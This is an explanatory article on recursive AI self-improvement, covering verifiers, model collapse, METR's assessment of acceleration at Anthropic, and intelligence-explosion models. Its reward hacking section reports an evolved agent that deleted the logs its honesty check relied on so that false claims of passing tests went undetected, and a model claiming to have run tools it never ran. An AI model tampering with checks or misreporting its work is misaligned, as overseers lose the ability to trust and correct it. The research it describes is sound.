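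Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. This is useful in an automatic system, but people had already instructed the planning agent, through its fixed rules, to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch for a gap between the two scores. The system also saw leaderboard results after every round, so the 0.86 doesn't come from a completely fresh test. The researchers ran the experiment only once, and scores vary by chance between training runs. The same system later trained models of 120 and 550 billion weights, but there were no human results to compare them with.

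### Why everything depends on the check

All these methods need a check that is easier or more reliable than the task itself. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Computer programs, formal proofs and board games offer checks of this kind.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right, and its next round of training uses only the answers that a checker accepts.

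| What the checker accepts | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of right answers, 5% of wrong ones | 285 | 35 | 89% |
| Half of each, whichever sound confident | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| 40% of right answers, 60% of wrong ones | 120 | 420 | 22% |

The first checker makes mistakes, but the answers it accepts are still much better material for the model to learn from than its average answer. If a checker accepts a fraction *a* of the right answers and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones, selection multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by *a*/*b*. For the first checker, *a*/*b* is 95/5, or 19.

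With the second checker, a/b is 1, so selection doesn't make the model more accurate. The model's score will still go up because it learns to sound confident. The checker may soon accept nearly all of its answers instead of half, while 30% of them are right, as before. The third checker accepts persuasive mistakes more often than correct answers, so training makes the model worse while raising its score.

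*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a self-play experiment in which a model judged its own answers. The model accepted more and more of them, but its accuracy on a hidden test did not improve. In a robotics experiment, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task the changes were meant for.

The obvious safeguard is to measure progress on problems that were not used in selection. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement and found that 60% did this. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice more and tested the results, so most of the published gains could be partly due to a lucky run.

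Many jobs in AI research have no easy check. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers they had not seen. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they stuck with approaches that were plainly failing and were bad at deciding what evidence would answer the question. No program could have marked those decisions as right or wrong while the agents were working.

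Even a perfect checker can only select from what the model produces. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will, with enough attempts, produce a solution it can learn from, but if it never solves the problem, the checker has nothing to accept. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further and states as a law that no loop creates capability, because every gain either comes from outside or is something the system could already show.

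Whether that is true depends on what counts as importing. A checker's verdict on a new attempt comes from outside in the sense that it is information the model didn't have. But the attempt can be something nobody has seen before, as AlphaEvolve's multiplication method was, and a long series of small verified steps can lead far from where the model began. The same paper's practical conclusion is easier to accept: "to widen self-improvement, build verifiers."

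### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. A system can do this when a fixed checker has a blind spot, and an agent that can edit its own code may also be able to interfere with the check.

This happened in a further experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and that all the tests had passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues asked their system to evolve an agent that no longer did this, and scored each new agent automatically from records of its tool use. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the records the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect its false reports, which continued. Another agent scored only 1.67, but had reduced the false reports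 without tampering with the check.

The system generates many changes and favours those with the best scores. A change that disables the check gets an excellent score, so the system can favour it without any intention to cheat. The researchers had hidden the check's code from the agents, and hacking became more common when they left it visible.

Selection can also reduce reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on a type of programming that they had not used for selection, and compared the scores the agents could see with results on hidden tests. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for later ones, compared with 39% for the company's own product. This happened without anyone selecting for honesty, likely because the outer loop judged agents on hidden data, where a trick that only raises the visible score brings no advantage. A rate of about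 one in three is still far too high for an agent meant to work unsupervised.

### Model collapse

Training on output that nobody checks causes a different problem, even without a score to exploit. Imagine a language in which a certain word makes up one in every 1,000 words, and a model that learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the sample doesn't contain the word is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

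If a rare word is missing from a model's training text, the model never learns or writes it. A second model trained only on the first one's output can't learn it either, and will lose some other rare words in the same way. Each generation also adds its own mistakes to the text the next one learns from. This gradual loss of variety and accuracy is called model collapse.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous model's output. Given the start of a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth generation continued it with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When every generation also trained on a tenth of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse.

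Real text helps because it brings back what the models have dropped. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the effect in 2024 for linear regression, the fitting of a straight line or its equivalent to data. If each generation's output replaces all earlier data, the error after n generations is n times the original error, and so grows without limit. If the output is added to a pool that still contains the real data, generation i supplies only a share 1/i of the pool, and its contribution to the error shrinks with the square of that share:

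1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

The error then never exceeds 1.64 times the original, however many generations follow.

Verifying data removes mistakes before the next model can learn them. It doesn't restore variety, because a checker can reject a wrong answer but can't supply a rare one that the model has stopped giving. This is one reason Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, and argues that self-improvement needs diverse input. STaR and A-Evolve-Training also return to the same original model in every round, so damage to the weights in one round doesn't carry over to the next.

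### Five levels, and whose "self"?

In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions proposed a scale for such systems in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They count an improvement only if it lasts beyond a single task and successors inherit it, which excludes a chatbot that corrects one of its answers. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve without human intervention* outlines the levels:

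- At level 1, the AI carries out improvement procedures that people have designed.
- At level 2, it chooses how to upgrade itself.
- At levels 3 and 4, it works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after its release.
- At level 5, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves.

By this description, STaR is at level 1, since people specified every step. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its own upgrades, which puts it at about level 2. A-Evolve-Training is harder to place. Its planning agent revised the search method, which sounds like level 5, but people wrote the rules it had to follow and chose the task and the model. So a system can have a feature of the highest level without having reached the levels below it.

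*ZGCM-1* (2026) uses another scale, which measures how independently AI works in developing models. The top level is reserved for a system that also chooses the research objectives. The ZGCM-1 team rated the tasks in its own project between levels 2 and 4, so this scale also had no single level that described the whole project.

Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He quotes Chen, Wang and Qu's survey, which holds that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." If so, people are still present in the loop through the signal they chose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar demand, that anyone who calls a process autonomous should state how much people are involved and where. For the experiments above, the answers are these:

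| System | What made the changes | What it changed | What people had fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent itself | Its scaffold | The model, the coding problems, the rule for picking parents |
| STaR | A fixed training program | The model's weights | The questions and correct answers |
| SEAL | The model, through its notes | Its weights | The passages and questions |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models | Other programs | The problem, the first version, the scoring code |
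| A-Evolve-Training | Coding agents | Another model's training | The starting model, the tests, the rules for planning |

In A-Evolve-Training, agents trained a Nemotron model in rounds, and the model did none of the work of improving itself. The round 2 model, for example, had no part in making the round 3 model. The agents ended with a better plan but were otherwise no better than when they started. This is a striking case of AI improving AI, but it is hard to call it self-improvement.

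*From AGI to ASI* (2026) replies that "self" means only that the process applies to itself, with no philosophical implication, and that "auto-improvement" would do just as well. This answers anyone who thinks the term implies a mind, but not Salvaggio's practical question. If people supply the goal, the data and the test, the system can only improve at what they thought to measure, and it stops improving when their test is no longer informative.

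Yang, an expert interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), suggests that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks by itself. Yang thinks today's models can't do this, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. People may hand over such decisions one at a time. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that because the handover is gradual, there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

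## How much is AI already speeding up AI development?

If people hand over the work of building models one decision at a time, the companies that build the models should notice first. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures that seem to conflict on how much of their research AI now does. AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Anthropic's models appear to be improving about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Part of the confusion comes from treating three quantities as one: the code a company writes, the hours its researchers save, and the progress its models make.

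### From code to progress

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

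Even eight times as much good code wouldn't save seven eighths of anyone's time, because researchers also read, plan, discuss and wait. Suppose coding takes up a share p of the job and AI makes it s times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If coding takes up half of the time a job takes and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the job would be only twice as fast.

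Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied this reasoning in reverse. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so either the extra code is worth something or the rest of the job has sped up too. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents more than double a researcher's output. The models assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if Claude writes ten lines where a person would have written five. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

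Researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily improve their models twice as fast. A training run takes weeks no matter how quickly someone wrote the code, experiments have to share the same chips, and researchers tend to use up the easiest ideas first.

AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company's internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate rather than accelerating, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

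### Why asking the researchers isn't enough

A trial that METR ran in early 2025 suggests that people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them can be badly wrong. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% beforehand, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

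One possible reason is distraction. In the online discussion *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant wrote that many of the gains from AI were lost to browsing social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished. The participant had been more careful during the trial, so distraction can't be the whole explanation.

The 19% slowdown is out of date. METR began a follow-up later in 2025, and by February 2026 the developers who had returned from the first trial were taking about 18% less time with AI, though the range of uncertainty still included a small slowdown. By then the experiment had become hard to run because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed some of the tasks where it helped most. The finding about self-reports is less out of date, because newer models don't make people better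 at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

Honest answers about speed can also mislead. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done (HotNews.ro, *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari a studiat pe propriii programatori*). This extra work saves no hours. It may still be useful, but people presumably skipped much of it before because it wasn't worth the time. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and the value of what people produced in its own survey, and still warned that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

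In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a report on the risks of automated research. The survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR later got a much closer look at Anthropic and published the results on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time at the company from August 12 to October 29, and its staff held about 15 interviews. They examined data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa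 (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI had designed. No single benchmark works for long, because early models fail the hard ones and later models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. The index combines many benchmarks by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, then finding the values that best fit all the scores with the curve

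expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests.

METR then compared how fast the capability values of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the later rate as about 29 points a year on the graph, which implies that the earlier rate was about 15.

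Three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 affect METR's estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5 because METR added data from newer models. The newer models also made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. Dprkay replotted the data and found that a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived fits quite well, if the trend afterwards is also about 1.6 times as steep as before.

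Brinsa points out that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters because capability has no natural unit. If a model goes from passing half of an easy test to passing half of a hard one, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the second test is, which the scores alone don't show.

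When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier progress was underestimated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would make the acceleration partly an illusion. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like a speed-up.

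Based on more than the index, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani contrast these with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and where METR knows much less about the pace of improvement.

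### How much of it was due to AI?

The faster pace could have several causes. METR first looked at computing power, the usual explanation for better models, and was confident that Anthropic had not begun increasing its training compute faster than before. The remaining possible causes include more staff, better training methods and the use of AI.

In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for an older model a few months earlier. METR treated the polls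 as very weak evidence, which seems right given its own trial.

From this evidence, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called the estimate substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. If the pace actually rose only to 1.3, AI added 0.24. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

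In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a rival explanation for why Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025. They may have gotten a one-time benefit from being trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started this kind of training, and coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their later speedup was by about the same factor.

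METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. If both are true, AI's contribution must have grown as the other causes faded, because the index kept rising at a roughly constant rate. That could well have happened, since the gains from a new training method do run out. But a single cause could have produced the same steady rise, so confirming METR's account requires the internal evidence.

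Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with the leaders. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much is due to AI. Their explanation could still hold even if training compute didn't grow faster, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and smaller experiments.

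The other companies' results give some support to the doubters. If coding agents were enough to double the pace of research, companies with similar agents should have sped up as well, but so far a doubling due to AI has been found at only one company. Google DeepMind's index showed no significant change. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch's own estimate since late 2024. The comparison is far from conclusive, because the two figures cover different models and periods, OpenAI's average includes months when its agents were much weaker, and each company built its index differently.

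### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had also turned down a small number of METR's requests for data. Midway through the work, it dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

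Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster, making the risks worse. If the speed-up is real, that is a serious reason to withhold the details. Withholding them also protects Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

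Brinsa describes an earlier case in which the public got incomplete information. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its best estimate was only slightly under 2, and it thought the true figure was probably lower but could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

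Outsiders cannot check METR's judgment, so the weight it deserves depends partly on METR's independence and prior expectations. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team changed its mind after seeing confidential data, so it probably saw something persuasive. But METR says that much of that data had several plausible interpretations, and other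 people might have read it differently.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about what its agents do. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished the tasks that its researchers gave them without any human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates differ a lot by the kind of work:

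| Task | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

An agent that watches a training run mostly has to notice when something goes wrong. Launching a run requires many correct choices in a row, and a mistake can waste a lot of computing power.

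A success rate of 46% doesn't mean that researchers save 46% of their time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the researcher has to start again whenever the agent has failed. The average time is then

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours,

a saving of about 29%. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, and the researcher would have done better without the agent. OpenAI's researchers do report that agents need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes, as TechRadar writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

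Researchers can partly avoid this problem by running many agents at once and using whatever works. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts per day, about 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and a company can spend more on AI without getting faster. OpenAI cautioned in September that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't increase as much as its measures of research activity.

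The rise from 23% to 46% may also overstate or understate how much the agents improved, because researchers chose which tasks to hand over. They may have learned to pick tasks that agents do well, which would raise the rate, or trusted better agents with harder tasks, which would lower it.

Naam used the same kind of data to estimate the length of task that agents can finish 80% of the time. His estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's time-horizon graph, which is based on tidier tasks, are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

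OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, losing 40% of its people to keep the agents breaks even when the agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This is far below the factor of 12 in Anthropic's polls. It is still based on self-reports, but deciding what to give up may have made people think harder than voting with an emoji.

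### Assistance or automation?

The fourth part of the popular claim is that the system can improve itself. These companies mostly describe people deciding what to do and AI helping them do it faster. Anthropic's staff told METR that this was the main way AI sped up their research. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though the researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting it soon might.

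Some smaller jobs are already automated. An OpenAI agent that watches a training run overnight without anyone having to step in has replaced a person for that task. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That month Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its model research. This is a better measure of automation than a count of lines of code, but it doesn't show how much faster or better the work gets. If Claude led the easier quarter of the projects, for example, its effect on progress could be small.

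The ideas behind new models are harder to delegate to AI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

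These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to say after a long conversation who had an idea. However, these people had every reason to want the credit themselves. One of them still felt better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

Google DeepMind's position has become less clear since October. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, the weak sense of the term. Either the situation changed within weeks, or his general remark was less precise than the company's measurements. Until the company publishes new ones, the October figures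 are the better evidence.

The data support weak recursion, in which models help people build the next models, and they show agents taking over more of the routine work. They don't show an AI system designing and building its own successor. They also cover too short a period to show whether the gains compound. If each generation sped up the work on the next, Anthropic's index should keep getting steeper, and METR did see hints that some growth rates had recently risen again. But the data METR could publish show only one change of slope, about a year old, with a roughly straight line on either side.

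## Could self-improvement run away?

Anthropic's index doesn't yet show self-improvement running away. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it was bound to run away once a machine became better than people at designing machines.

### Good's missing premise

Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reprints the core of the argument, which goes like this:

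1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The last step doesn't follow. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs one with 110, which designs one with 115, which designs one with 117.5, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine is better than its designer, but none ever reaches 120. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects to Good's "unquestionably" for this reason. Gains may shrink because new ideas get harder to find, or because the process runs short of something that intelligence can't supply.

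In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated a premise that would support the case for runaway self-improvement. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% better than its designer could then build one that is 10% better again, so the percentage gains would never shrink. But if every generation takes a year to build, growth stays at 10% a year. For the growth rate to keep rising, each gain has to make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder.

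A simple formula expresses this condition:

dA/dt = kAˢ,

where A is the system's ability, dA/dt is how fast it improves, k sets the overall pace, and s measures how strongly ability feeds back into improvement once the growing difficulty is taken off. Each doubling of A takes 2¹⁻ˢ times as long as the one before. With s = 0.8, that is about 1.15, so each doubling takes 15% longer. With s = 1.2, it is about 0.87, so each takes 13% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

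| s | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (1,024 times the ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |

With s = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + 0.87³ + … ≈ 7.7 years.

No real process follows this curve to the end. The hundredth doubling would take about 35 seconds, which is too short to train or test anything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that progress is limited because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Economists have also tested such formulas mainly on growth of a few percent a year. The paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers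 at OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore uses "intelligence explosion" for a finite speed-up, in which AI makes years of progress in months or less.

The table also shows that ability can grow a great deal without running away. With s = 0.8, it grows a thousandfold in 20 years, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

### Estimates of the feedback

Chan and colleagues estimate s for a future in which AI does all the research on AI software. They assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to the quality of the software, and write

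s = 1 + λ − β,

where λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They take their values from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of three areas of AI research. The averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, give s = 1.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

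The same curve reaches infinity less than two months after that, so its later dates are not very reliable. The estimate of s is also uncertain, since in two of the three areas its 90% range includes values at which progress would slow down. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make discoveries 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because people working on the same problems tend to duplicate each other's work.

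One possible explanation is that researchers' computing power also grew during the years the study covers. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would make the estimate of s too high. Other errors could make it too low. For example, most such estimates ignore the later stages of training and better scaffolds.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough today, while people still do much of the work. They use the Epoch index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. To see how much a point adds now, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers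 was still doubtful. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or about 9% a point, well short of 15%.

The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, so the true average gain per point may be even lower. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, each of those points would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been growing, and their paper came out before METR reported how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. So their result doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues' estimate, since the feedback can be too weak while AI only assists and become strong enough once AI does nearly everything.

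METR (2026) published a note by two people who co-wrote the economics paper, and they describe the calculation as a loose first draft. They list several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, find none of them overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### When part of the work stays slow

The parts of AI research that don't speed up could limit overall progress, just as faster coding does little to speed up the rest of a researcher's job. If 80% of the work runs ten times faster and the other 20% stays at its old speed, the whole runs about 3.6 times faster. However fast the 80% becomes, the whole can't run more than five times faster.

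This limit holds only while the slow part of the work stays the same size. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both getting more research out of each chip and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share fell from 20% to 5% in the example, the same tenfold speedup of the other tasks would make the whole project 6.9 times faster instead of 3.6. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study that found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

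AI may also run out of improvements to make in the areas where it helps most. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of limit to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until the parts that AI can't improve catch up.

### Chips and experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, compared with 10% for the final training runs. A million automated researchers with no extra chips might still be limited by how many experiments they could run.

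Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace extra computing power. In their main model it can do so easily, and a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and in that case extra thinking can hardly replace computing power at all. So the answer depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large AI systems. They can already predict some properties of large AI models from very small ones. But the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, brings large gains with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains with little, so a company that tested it only on small models might have missed much of its value.

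Researchers also compete with customers for chips. In an Economist article that Hindustan Times republished, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that serving more paying customers leaves a company with less capacity for research in the short term. In the longer run, customers' money pays for more chips, but this feedback is much slower than software research because factories and data centres take years to build and can face local opposition. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

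### The time a generation takes

A large training run can take three months or more, however quickly the researchers think. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how such delays affect runaway self-improvement, using the reproduction number from epidemiology. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other. Similarly, if a small gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in the next generation, the gains grow with each generation.

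If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a new generation takes six months, a small gain can grow by at most half every six months, however fast the research is. Companies can avoid part of this delay by improving a model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

Burtsev's model also distinguishes fast progress from runaway progress. A company that doubles its budget may improve its models faster even while its reproduction number stays below one, and progress may not visibly accelerate for some time after the number passes one. The number can also fall below one again as the remaining problems get harder, which would end the runaway phase until someone found a new approach.

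Self-improvement can also run away across several companies when it would not in any one of them alone. Suppose each of two companies turns a gain into a further gain 0.7 times as large, and also gets 0.4 times the other's gain by copying its ideas, hiring its staff or using its tools. If both make the same gain, each then gets a further gain 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as large, so the gains grow, which measurements inside a single company would miss.

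### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley's objection combines several of these limits. He says a self-improving system would have to improve its own training and hardware and test the results in the real world. He told Live Science that the harder problem is building a system that can do the necessary research without human experts.

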